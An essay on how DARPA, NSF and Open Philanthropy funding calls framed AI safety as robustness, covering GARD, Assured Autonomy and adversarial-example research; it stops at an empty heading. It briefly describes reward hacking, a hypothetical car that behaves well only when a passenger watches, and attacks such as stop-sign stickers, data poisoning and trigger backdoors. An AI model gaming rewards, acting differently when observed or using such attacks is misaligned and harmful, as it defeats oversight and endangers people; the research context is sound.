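# Government and philanthropic funding calls that defined AI safety as robustness

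## What a funding call decides, and four meanings of robustness

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether they break down, serve a malicious user or pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much academic work in the field depends on outside money, a good part of which reaches universities through funding calls. A funding call is a public invitation to propose research, in which a funder sets out what it will pay for and how it will judge proposals. Some funders call it a solicitation or a request for proposals, and US defense agencies often call it a broad agency announcement.

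Between 2019 and 2026, several funders issued calls that defined for academics what counted as making AI safe. The funders included the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which finances speculative research for the Pentagon; the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that supports university science; and Open Philanthropy, a private grantmaker, since renamed Coefficient Giving, that recommends grants paid largely by the foundation Good Ventures. Many of their calls treated safety as robustness, which roughly means behaving correctly when conditions turn bad, but funders have used the word for at least four different problems. For each call, we can ask which of these problems it funded and whether academics did anything different as a result.

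### How a call steers research

At DARPA, one program manager drafts the call, picks the reviewers, reads every proposal (barring a conflict of interest) and recommends which ones to fund, according to the agency's guide to broad agency announcements (DARPA, 2023). The reviewers must be government staff, and outside experts may comment only on the parts within their specialty. A senior official checks the recommendations. The manager can also influence who applies, because teams often send a short abstract first and the manager tells them whether to go on to a full proposal.

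A funding call's schedule also affects who can compete. DARPA posted *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, its call for defenses against attacks on machine learning, on February 12, 2019. Abstracts were due two weeks later and full proposals by April 11. Eight weeks is not long to enter a new field, so labs already working in or near it had an advantage.

The federal procurement rule titled *Broad agency announcement* lets agencies use this kind of call for research that advances knowledge, but not to buy a particular system. According to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Contracting Cone*, reviewers need not weigh the proposals against each other, since applicants are answering a broad research problem and not bidding on the same job. DARPA therefore cannot use such a call to order one specific defense, but it can choose the research problem that proposals must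 address.

It does that in the scope section and, often more revealingly, in the out-of-scope clause, which lists related topics the funder considered and rejected. In the GARD call, DARPA excluded data theft, generic cybersecurity and "general noise robustness". It excluded noise because an attacker can reliably produce inputs that random noise would almost never produce. A researcher with a good method for blurry photographs would have either not applied or rewritten the proposal.

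A call's required sections shape every proposal, including those that are not funded. In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call issued with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the National Science Foundation (NSF) warned that it would return without review any proposal missing a required section, such as the safety plan. Applicants also learn from the review criteria what to emphasize. DARPA's guide lists technical merit, contribution to the agency's mission and realistic costs. NSF uses intellectual merit and "broader impacts", meaning benefit to society, and can add criteria for a given program. The National Science Board (2025), which oversees NSF, recommended keeping intellectual merit and renaming broader impacts "Societal Benefits". NSF has since proposed rewriting its whole proposal guide, as Cobb reported in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (2026).

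DARPA and NSF differ most in what happens after the award. DARPA planned GARD as a 48-month program in phases of 12, 18 and 18 months, with progress meetings twice a year, numerical targets that rose with each phase, and a government evaluator to run the tests. It reserved the right to pay in increments, with options for continued work at the end of a phase, so a team could do respectable science and still lose the next installment. The testing and phases distinguish DARPA's programs more than the legal form of the award does, since DARPA can also issue grants.

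An NSF grant gives the researcher much more independence. For its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, NSF offered up to $800,000 over up to three years, or up to $1.5 million over up to four. NSF said that three to ten outside experts would usually review each proposal. Grantees had to submit an annual report, attend an annual meeting, and validate their methods using a plan they had written themselves. NSF made the award decisions, and its philanthropic partners only observed the review.

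A private foundation that makes its own grants has more freedom than either agency. No procurement rule requires it to publish criteria or consult outside reviewers, and its staff can approach a researcher without issuing a call. With a prize, the sponsor publishes a task and a scoring rule, people do the work at their own expense, and the sponsor pays the winners afterward. The sponsor steers the work almost entirely through the scoring rule.

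### Four problems for one car

A self-driving car can illustrate all four meanings of robustness. Its vision software is a machine learning model, a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing out rules. The model takes an image $x$, and a loss function $L$ gives a number for how bad its answer is when the correct answer is $y$. Developers adjust the model's internal settings, $\theta$, to make the average loss small:

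$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]$$

Here $P$ stands for the distribution of training examples and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over them.

**Adversarial robustness** is correct behavior on inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause errors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that DARPA's call later used as a baseline for new defenses. For each input, an attacker picks any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$. The developer takes the worst loss the attacker can cause, averages that over the inputs, and tries to make the result small:

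$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

A common choice of $S$ lets the attacker shift every pixel by an amount too small to notice. If the loss stays near zero, no attack inside $S$ works, whatever method the attacker uses. This is hard to achieve, and the team's best network got only 46% right under attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks outside $S$. This is a problem for a car, because a sticker changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount.

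In a famous experiment from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the targeted classifier misread it in 100% of lab images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. DARPA (2019) introduced GARD with a similar story, in which a car misreads an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit and accelerates through it.

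The sticker problem is real, but a result on a classifier alone overstates the danger to a whole vehicle. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published attacks on four commercial vehicle models, using attacks that hide a sign rather than change its apparent meaning. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and vehicle, though certain functions failed every time. One likely reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign, once detected, until the car has passed it, so an attack must succeed at every moment when the car might detect the sign. An attack that worked 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments would hide the sign throughout only about 12% of the time.

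**Robustness to distribution shift** needs no attacker. The car meets conditions that differ from its training data, and what matters is the average loss on the data it meets in use, $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[L(\theta,x,y)]$$

Developers cannot collect all of $Q$ in advance. In October 2025, Waymo's robotaxis could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and its engineers were still working on snowier weather, according to the company's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). Flooded streets are a different condition from rain. In November 2026, Waymo suspended rides in San Francisco after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Five days later it was pausing Bay Area rides again ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News' *Waymo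 pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing service is a sensible response to distribution shift, but it does not make the model more robust.

**Control of tail risk** concerns rare, severe events. The quantity of interest is the probability that the loss exceeds some threshold $\tau$:

$$\Pr(L>\tau)$$

Financial analysts call this the exceedance probability, the term used in *Tail-risk protection* (2020). *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies the same kind of probability to AI catastrophes. An average can conceal this probability. Suppose one car causes 1 unit of damage every thousand miles, and another causes 1,000 units once in a million miles. Their average loss per mile is identical, but only the second car causes fatal accidents. For this reason, *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) warns that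 a model with a low average error and a heavy upper tail is unsafe for uses such as autonomous driving.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) shows that if a failure has a small probability $p$ per trial, the chance of seeing none in $c/p$ trials is close to $e^{-c}$. If a failure happens on average once in a million miles, a million test miles leave a 37% chance of seeing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes three million miles, and any change to the software may mean repeating the test.

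**Robustly pursuing the intended goal** has no accepted formula. Suppose developers reward the car for prompt arrivals and few passenger complaints, hoping for a punctual car that obeys the law. Training might instead produce one that obeys the speed limit only when the cabin camera shows a passenger awake. That car could read every stickered sign and drive well in snow while still pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers call this misalignment. NSF came close to describing it in its 2023 call, which listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among undesirable behaviors.

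The other three formulas start from a loss $L$ that somebody has already written down. Here, $L$ may not capture what people wanted, and the trained system may not be pursuing it at all. One can write a symbol for the intended loss, but nobody knows how to define that loss for driving, let alone for a general-purpose assistant. Testing does not remove these doubts either, since the speeding car would pass every test in which the passenger stayed awake.

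### Why one fix need not bring the others

The best evidence concerns adversarial robustness and distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 image models in 213 test conditions. A model that drops from 90% to 76% on new images is still more accurate on them than one that drops from 80% to 75%, but it has lost more accuracy. To separate robustness from accuracy, the researchers measured how far each model's accuracy on the new images exceeded what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it did not always help.

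In one partial exception, models trained against attacks held up better than predicted on small changes between neighboring video frames, by 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on another. But this training also lowered their overall accuracy, and on average they still got fewer of the changed frames right than comparable models trained without it.

Weather is closer to the driving case. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested a standard image classifier on pictures with artificial snow, fog, blur and similar damage. Adversarial training and training on random noise each mostly improved the kind of robustness they were designed for. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the damaged pictures from 39.2% to 29.1%, with fog and low contrast among the worst cases, while training on random noise raised it to about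 50%. Under one kind of attack, however, the noise-trained model reached only 28%, compared with 58.5% for the adversarially trained one.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, that errors under attack and errors in noise are signs of the same weakness, so progress on one should bring progress on the other. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) partly supports them. Adversarial training beat standard training on each type of corruption in its main comparison, although in further results every method did worse on fog and contrast. That study limited the total size of the attacker's change, whereas Rusak and colleagues' worst results came from training that capped the change to each pixel, which may partly explain why the findings differ. A defense against stickers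 might therefore help in snow, but a developer could not count on it.

Tail risk can remain after either fix because both formulas still average over inputs, and one terrible input in a million barely changes an average. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that if safety training aimed at the tail lowers every risk score by the same factor, the shape of the tail stays the same and a forecast of the worst case may still be too low. Better vision would not make the speeding car slow down, because it would only improve what the car perceives.

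These differences affected which funding a lab could apply for. DARPA excluded work on general noise robustness in 2019, while in 2023 NSF welcomed work on tail risks and unfamiliar conditions but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. A lab with a defense against adversarial stickers could therefore fit DARPA's call, and one with a method for handling snow could fit NSF's. In 2025, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* again distinguished natural shifts in the data from an adversary's manipulation.

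Whether the calls changed what academics did is harder to establish, because researchers can describe work they would have done anyway in the funder's terms. The GARD call gives some reason to suspect this. By early 2019, before DARPA had paid anyone under the program, it already described a "rapidly proliferating" area with dozens of published attacks and defenses. Finding out what the money added would require comparing what the winning labs published before and after their awards with what similar labs published without them.

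## How robustness joined the AI safety agenda, 2016 to 2018

Before DARPA posted the GARD call in 2019, researchers had begun to list robustness as part of AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) was an influential early list. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. One of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from an earlier funding call by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

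### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, meaning unintended harm from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If designers reward the robot only for a clean office, it may knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects) or switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Designers may also know what they want but be unable to check it often. For instance, the robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object (scalable oversight). Even with the right objective, the robot might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while learning by trial and error (safe exploration), or carry habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

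Only the last of these has "robustness" in its name. Safe exploration overlaps with tail risk, since work on it includes methods for keeping very bad results unlikely. The other three concern the objective itself and are closer to misalignment. Adversarial robustness is not on the list, and Amodei and colleagues put attacks on machine learning under "security", a neighboring topic like privacy and fairness. They did discuss deceptive inputs under reward hacking, but there the danger is that the robot itself will find and exploit errors in a learned reward function.

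For distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) set the goal of a model that often does well on new data and can detect when it is doing badly. One existing method gives each training example $x$ the weight $Q(x)/P(x)$, its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If snowy scenes make up 1% of the training images but 20% of the images in use, each one counts 20 times as much. The method assumes that the right answer for an image stays the same in both settings. Nobody can check that without correct answers from the new setting, so the model could fail without anyone noticing. The weights also become unmanageable when the two settings differ a lot.

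Amodei and colleagues deliberately used ordinary machine learning terms. They thought that arguing about superintelligent systems with badly chosen goals could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that researchers could study accidents without such scenarios. They suggested experiments for each problem. One was to build a speech recognizer that detects when noise or an unfamiliar accent has made it unreliable, which a researcher could do without holding any view about superintelligence.

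This probably helped robustness more than the rest of the list. Amodei and colleagues found a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, but less on wrong objectives, where their suggestions were more tentative. So a university funder that wanted to support AI safety could find experienced applicants and reviewers more easily for the robustness problems than for the others.

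*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests three of the list's definitions against real cases and still calls the list "commonly cited". In 2018, Ortega and Maini made robustness one of three main headings in AI safety, alongside specification and assurance, according to *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). Their robustness heading covers unsafe behavior that follows any disturbance to the system, which can include an attacker's changes as well as unfamiliar surroundings.

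### Assurance for machines that learn

DARPA came to the subject from vehicle engineering. It posted the call for its Assured Autonomy program on August 18, 2017, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a listing on the government contract tracker HigherGov. Engineers commonly support the safety of a vehicle with an assurance case, a structured argument that ties each safety claim to evidence from design and testing. DARPA (2017) explained in its announcement that existing methods assumed a system stops learning once it enters service. Road testing could not supply the missing evidence. In *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a briefing for applicants, program manager Sandeep Neema cited a RAND Corporation estimate that such testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

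DARPA proposed "continual assurance", in which designers would give provisional assurance before deployment and the system would keep checking it during use. For example, a team might show that a car will brake in time as long as its camera images resemble the training data. Neema called this conditional evidence. A monitor in the car would check whether the images still resemble that data. If they did not, confidence in the safety claim would fall and a simpler safeguard would take over, perhaps by stopping the car.

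Applicants could propose design and verification tools, monitors and safer learning methods, ways to update an assurance case during operation, or vehicles on which to test all of these. Neema gave illustrative targets for the three phases and asked applicants to devise their own along the same lines:

| Measure | Existing methods | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of a system that tools can verify | 10 or more, with no learned components | 20, with 1–2 learned components | 40, with 2–4 | 100, with 4–6 |
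| Extra computing for monitors | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth as many | a hundredth | a thousandth |

Of the four problems, Assured Autonomy mostly addressed distribution shift, and one of its research topics was detecting when conditions had moved away from the training data. It was also somewhat concerned with tail risk, because DARPA complained that simulation gave little confidence about rare, severe events. Neema mentioned "adversarial environments" when he stated the goal, but his example of an adversary was a vessel trying to evade an autonomous ship, and he did not mention doctored images.

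HigherGov lists 34 bids in its record of one contract that resulted from the call, worth about $10 million when it was awarded to the research company HRL Laboratories in May 2018. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first phase, in which a team from Berkeley and two companies, working with Boeing, tested its monitors on a small taxiing aircraft. When the monitors detected an obstacle, the aircraft steered around it, and when something obscured the camera, it stopped until it could continue safely. DARPA gave no failure rates, and Neema said the technologies still needed important work before anyone could deploy them.

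DARPA's phrase "learning-enabled" reappeared in the title of NSF's 2023 call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* page defines a learning-enabled cyber-physical system, such as a vehicle, as one with at least one learning-enabled component. In a webinar notice, NSF described a learning-enabled system as one with "embedded machine-learning components". The similarity suggests that NSF borrowed the term, but nobody appears to have documented this. NSF's definition is broader, since DARPA's covers only physical systems and requires the learned component to operate in a changing, unstructured environment.

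### Attacks as a security problem

NSF funded research on attacks on machine learning through its cybersecurity program. On October 24, 2018, *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Patringenaru, 2018) announced the University of California San Diego's part in a new research center. NSF made the five-year grant the lead award in a $78.2 million set of more than 225 cybersecurity and privacy projects. In *Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the center's University of Virginia members quote its purpose as understanding the "security risks of the use of machine learning" and finding ways to manage them. Patrick McDaniel of Penn State led the center, with colleagues from Stanford, Berkeley, Wisconsin, Virginia and San Diego.

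UC San Diego's announcement listed three lines of work. Researchers would defend trained models against adversarial inputs, and measure the strength of a defense and the resources an attack requires. They would develop training methods that an attacker could not manipulate. They would also study model theft and the use of models to generate fake content. The goals did not include handling distribution shift without an attacker or preventing a system from pursuing the wrong objective.

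At least some of this work predated the grant. Kamalika Chaudhuri, who led the university's part of the center, had already written a paper with colleagues on why certain classifiers are vulnerable, and the university used it to illustrate the research. Center members were also already involved in a summer school on trustworthy machine learning. The grant may have let them do more work on a subject they already knew.

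### Were small changes a realistic threat?

By 2018, most researchers who proposed defenses assumed that an attacker could make only small changes to an image. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that this assumption had little to do with security. They identified more than fifty papers that used roughly this rule, but could not find a compelling real case in which an attacker had to make the change undetectable.

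Real attackers have more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because viewers will put up with it. A spammer can design an image from scratch. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Carmakers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down.

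Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model will get an ordinary image wrong. Many defenses lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which made this attack easier. In one comparison of models, using a particular defended model made sense only if attackers of the assumed kind would be present at least 7.1% of the time.

In their most telling experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested a defense for handwritten digits by Mądry and colleagues that nobody had yet broken with the small changes it was built to resist. They altered only background pixels, by large amounts, leaving the digits readable, and the defense failed every time. When they instead drew lines at random angles across the digits, it took a median of six tries to find an error.

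Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, partly disagreed. He pointed out that ordinary test images do not represent real conditions either, and that an attacker can repeatedly exploit a predictable error, even one that is rare in ordinary use. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help with security.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Mądry, gave the fullest reply in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They granted that the small-change rules were "highly limited" and did not match real threats well, but argued that attacks were worth studying to test the worst case as well as for security. A determined attacker might quickly find a rare failure that random testing would miss, and if a powerful attacker cannot make the system fail, random bad luck probably won't either. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak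 Attacks* (2018), by Uesato and colleagues, had already treated robustness to attack as a simpler stand-in for good behavior in the worst case.

This gave researchers a reason to count adversarial robustness as safety work. They could use a simulated attacker to find rare failures, whether or not a real one existed.

The argument works much better for identifying bad systems than for certifying good ones. As Carlini and colleagues said, a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. But a model that passes may still be fragile outside the limits of the test, as the digit experiment had shown. Even within those limits, evaluators usually cannot compute the true worst case, so a good score may only mean they did not search hard enough. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

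### A contest without the limit

Two months after Gilmer's paper, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed another option in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, which was to keep the worst-case goal and drop the limit on the attacker. Goodfellow worked on both papers, and Christiano, of OpenAI, worked on the second. The group described its contest as a test of "safety and robustness".

Each defender would submit a model that labels a picture as a bird or a bicycle, or abstains. The model would have to label 80% of a set of ordinary pictures correctly, so it could not win by always abstaining. Attackers would get the model and its code, and could submit any picture of a bird or bicycle, including a new photograph or a computer rendering. Attackers would break a defense if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model confidently chose the other label.

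Half of the prize pool would go to the first defense to survive 90 days, and the other half would go to attackers in small prizes. The organizers did not set the total in their proposal.

The contest's organizers had two main reasons for dropping the small-change limit. Real attackers do not observe it, as *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) explained. And a defense against small changes to every pixel may not stop someone who rotates the picture. But the limit had let researchers assume that a slightly altered picture of a bird still showed a bird, so without it the contest needed people to judge every attack.

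Brown and colleagues also calculated that the usual limit covers only one in $10^{4494}$ possible images, though their own formula gives roughly one in $10^{47354}$. Neither number matters much, because nearly all possible images are static, which the judges would have rejected.

The contest was to begin with a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two of which still used small changes. The organizers expected that people could beat these attacks without solving the real problem. They stopped both small-change attacks themselves with a trivial defense that added random noise and rounded off the model's answers.

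The contest's GitHub page, also titled *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists a Google Brain baseline from September 2018 that scored 1.6% against one of those attacks. By January 2019, a version of TRADES, a defense from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), had scored at least 95% against all three attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on everything. The organizers wrote that they were verifying the result and preparing to launch the full contest.

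The organizers seem never to have launched the contest, so its main idea, an attacker who could submit any picture, was apparently never tested in public. The last code change was on September 17, 2020, according to Good First Issue's project listing, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*.

The listing also shows the code under Open Philanthropy's account. Catherine Olsson, who had announced the challenge with Brown while at Google Brain, was by then working for Open Philanthropy. *Catherine Olsson ’08* (Collins 2020), a profile in her old school's magazine, mentions her job there and lists Google Brain and OpenAI as earlier employers. Open Philanthropy lists her as an investigator for its robustness grants to Mądry at MIT and to Dawn Song, a member of the NSF center, at Berkeley. It described both grants as supporting research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve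 AI safety".

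## DARPA's program against deception attacks, 2019 to 2024

DARPA also treated resistance to attack as a matter of safety. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an announcement the agency published six days before the GARD call, described attacks on machine learning as an "acute safety challenge". In it, program manager Hava Siegelmann said that "we must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived".

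GARD addressed deception attacks, which DARPA defined as manipulating a machine learning system's inputs to make it behave incorrectly, as with the stickers on the stop sign. In later AI safety research, "deception" usually means a model misleading people.

### An arms race that attackers were winning

According to DARPA, people attacking machine learning systems were ahead of those defending them. Each new defense prompted a stronger attack that got past it, and attackers needed to know less and less about the systems they fooled. Researchers were growing pessimistic because defending a system seemed much harder than attacking one. Some theoretical work suggested that deep neural networks, which most modern image recognition uses, would always be open to such attacks.

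The most promising defense DARPA described was adversarial training, a method from Mądry and colleagues in which developers train a model on inputs altered in the most damaging ways they can find. DARPA complained that the method is slow because developers must search for these alterations throughout training. It was more concerned that the method protects only against the kinds of alteration developers planned for.

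DARPA wanted defenses against broad classes of attack. It set three objectives: a theory of what makes a system defensible, general-purpose defenses, and a way of testing defenses in realistic scenarios. It would not fund defenses against a single attack or "evolutionary improvements" to existing practice. Siegelmann took the immune system as her model, because it remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. DARPA warned applicants that it would give no credit for imitating biology unless the defense worked.

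The call covered attackers with different powers. Some could tamper with the training data, which researchers call poisoning, and others could only alter the inputs to the finished system. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A blind attacker cannot query the model at all and has to hope that inputs that fool another model will also fool the target. DARPA thought researchers had neglected blind attacks, which can work even when developers keep the model secret. It also wanted more work on physical attacks, such as putting a sticker on a sign, because a defense that only looks for tampering with digital files will miss them.

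### What the teams had to build

DARPA divided the work into theory, defenses and a testbed. Theory teams had to publish papers and make progress on at least one of four topics, such as finding what makes a system vulnerable or working out the trade-offs of a defense in a given scenario. DARPA called the defenses "the heart of the GARD program". Each team building defenses had to state which scenarios its method could handle and where it would fail.

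The testbed team would write the software for testing everyone's defenses, including a library of published attacks. DARPA expected to choose several teams for theory and defenses and only one for the testbed. No organization could do both kinds of work, so none would evaluate its own defenses.

Every defense team had to work on still images and on sound, video or both. Teams could also add another type of input, such as text, infrared or lidar, which measures distance with lasers. DARPA thought that much earlier research had used image collections too simple to be informative, and it told teams to expect datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Research on sound was much further behind. DARPA wrote that nobody had yet published a physical attack on an audio system, or a defense against one. The program's first audio tests were to include telling apart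 20 speakers with the same language and accent.

The tests would become harder in each phase. For a self-driving car, a phase 1 team might protect one camera's reading of a sign. In phase 2 it would have to protect several cameras at once and deal with backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Such a model might read every stop sign correctly except those with a yellow dot. In phase 3 the team would combine different kinds of sensor, and its defense would have to adapt while the attacker knew everything about the model. DARPA promised at least one physical test in each phase.

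### How DARPA planned to keep score

DARPA built its scores from four accuracies, each the share of inputs that a system gets right. $N$ is the accuracy with no attack and no defense, and $P$ is the accuracy when someone attacks the undefended system. $B$ is the accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, such as the one by Mądry and colleagues. $M$ is the accuracy under attack with the new defense. The two main scores are:

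$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{M-P}{N-P}\qquad\qquad\text{DIBD}=\frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) is the new defense's gain divided by the baseline defense's gain.

Suppose a sign classifier gets 90% of signs right normally and 10% under attack. The baseline defense raises the 10% to 40%, and the new defense raises it to 50%. Then:

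$$\text{DFOM}=\frac{0.50-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.50\qquad\qquad\text{DIBD}=\frac{0.50-0.10}{0.40-0.10}=1.33$$

In phase 1, DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 and 1.3 for images, so this defense would pass, although the classifier would still misread half of the signs under attack. The goals then rose steeply, just as the attackers were getting stronger:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | one | several of the same kind | different kinds together |
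| Added attacks | published attacks on inputs or training data | black-box attacks, combined attacks, backdoors | white-box attacks with more resources |
| Image goals (DFOM / DIBD) | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video goals (DFOM / DIBD) | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

Some of these goals could be impossible to meet, depending on the baseline. To see why, divide the top and bottom of DIBD by $N-P$:

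$$\text{DIBD}=\frac{(M-P)/(N-P)}{(B-P)/(N-P)}=\frac{\text{DFOM of the new defense}}{\text{DFOM of the baseline}}$$

In the example, the baseline recovers 0.30 of the 0.80 lost to the attack, so its DFOM is 0.375, and 0.50 divided by 0.375 is 1.33.

If a defense can at best restore the accuracy the system had before the attack, its DFOM cannot exceed 1, and its DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. It can then meet the final image goal of 3 only if the baseline recovers less than a third of the lost accuracy. The baseline in the example recovers 37.5%, so a defense that recovered all of it would score only 2.67. Even a defense that raised accuracy above its pre-attack level could not score above 3, because the classifier would have to get more than 100% of the signs right.

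The problem could easily arise with the baseline that DARPA suggested. The best network by Mądry and colleagues got 46% right under attack on CIFAR-10. If an undefended network gets 95% right normally and none under attack, the baseline recovers 48% of the loss, and no defense can score above about 2.07. A team would need 60% accuracy under attack to score 1.3 and 92% to score 2, and no team could score 3. On the harder datasets that DARPA had in mind, a baseline would probably recover less, leaving more room for improvement.

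The final goal of 100 for sound and video can be met only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the loss. With the accuracies in the example, the baseline would have to get less than 10.8% right, compared with 10% for no defense. DARPA may have chosen this goal because it expected existing defenses for sound and video to do almost nothing.

When the baseline does almost nothing, though, DIBD depends heavily on luck. Suppose the undefended system gets 100 of 1,000 attacked recordings right and the new defense gets 600. If the baseline gets 105 right, the new defense scores 100, but five more correct answers from the baseline would halve that score to 50.

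DARPA knew that scores would vary with the choice of test inputs and asked teams to show the spread, but its rule for passing was unclear. It wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of the results. Read literally, this required a team to reach the target in only the best tenth of its samples. DARPA more likely meant that nine samples in ten should reach it, a much stricter test.

Neither score reflects how much a defense lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. If the new defense lowered the classifier's ordinary accuracy from 90% to 70%, its DFOM and DIBD would not change, since the 70% appears in neither formula. Yet if all errors matter equally, people would be better off without the defense unless attackers altered more than a third of the signs. DARPA also planned to record a defense's errors, computing time and energy use, among other things, and to consider them when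 judging whether a team had met a goal. An evaluator could have caught the problem that way.

The scores also depend on the strength of the attack used to test the new defense. DARPA warned that a team could game a simpler measure, the gap between $N$ and $M$, by choosing a weak attack. A weak attack can also inflate DFOM and DIBD. Suppose a new defense gets 80% right under a standard attack but only 15% under one designed specifically against it. With the other accuracies unchanged, its DFOM falls from 0.88 to 0.06. Researchers call these tailored attacks adaptive, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used them to test published defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

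### What DARPA ruled out

GARD teams had limited freedom to do that kind of testing themselves. DARPA told them to use only published attacks and ruled that developing new ones for their research was out of scope. The testbed team would add attacks as other people published them and adapt them to GARD's scenarios. If a team needed unpublished attacks, the government would negotiate a change to the team's work plan.

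An applicant known for breaking other people's defenses therefore had to propose something else. DARPA did not explain the rule. Perhaps it did not want to pay for new ways to fool machines, or feared that teams would write attack papers because attacking was easier. Either concern would be reasonable, but the rule left DARPA's own teams waiting for outsiders to publish the next attack, when its main complaint was that defenders only reacted to attackers.

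DARPA does not seem to have always applied the rule strictly. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes a way to attack systems and acknowledges DARPA under GARD's announcement number. The agency may have negotiated an exception or seen the attack as a tool for testing defenses.

The other exclusions affected different groups of applicants:

- **General noise robustness.** This exclusion, which left no room for methods aimed only at blur or fog, sits awkwardly with another line in the call, where DARPA said that GARD should make systems robust to the disturbances of real-world operation.
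- **Data theft, privacy and model inversion.** Model inversion means reconstructing private training data from a finished model. Experts on it could not apply with that work, because the attacker learns something from the model without making it behave incorrectly.
- **Generic cybersecurity.** A security group could not propose to protect the computer on which a model runs. It had to deal with a weakness in the model itself.
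- **Game theory, AI strategy and agent models.** DARPA considered these too broad for GARD but allowed their methods where an applicant could show that they helped. A game theorist could treat attacker and defender as two players. A researcher who wanted to know why an AI agent might pursue the wrong goal had no such opening, because in that case nobody is manipulating the inputs.
- **Methods that only detect attacks.** A detector might notice that someone has tampered with a stop sign, but the car still has to decide whether to stop. Applicants could include detection as one part of a defense.
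- **Military systems and datasets.** DARPA described GARD as basic research and did not expect to restrict publication. Teams could work on public data, and foreign organizations could take part. This exclusion probably made GARD more attractive to universities, but it also meant that a good result would not show whether a defense worked on military equipment.

### Who received the money

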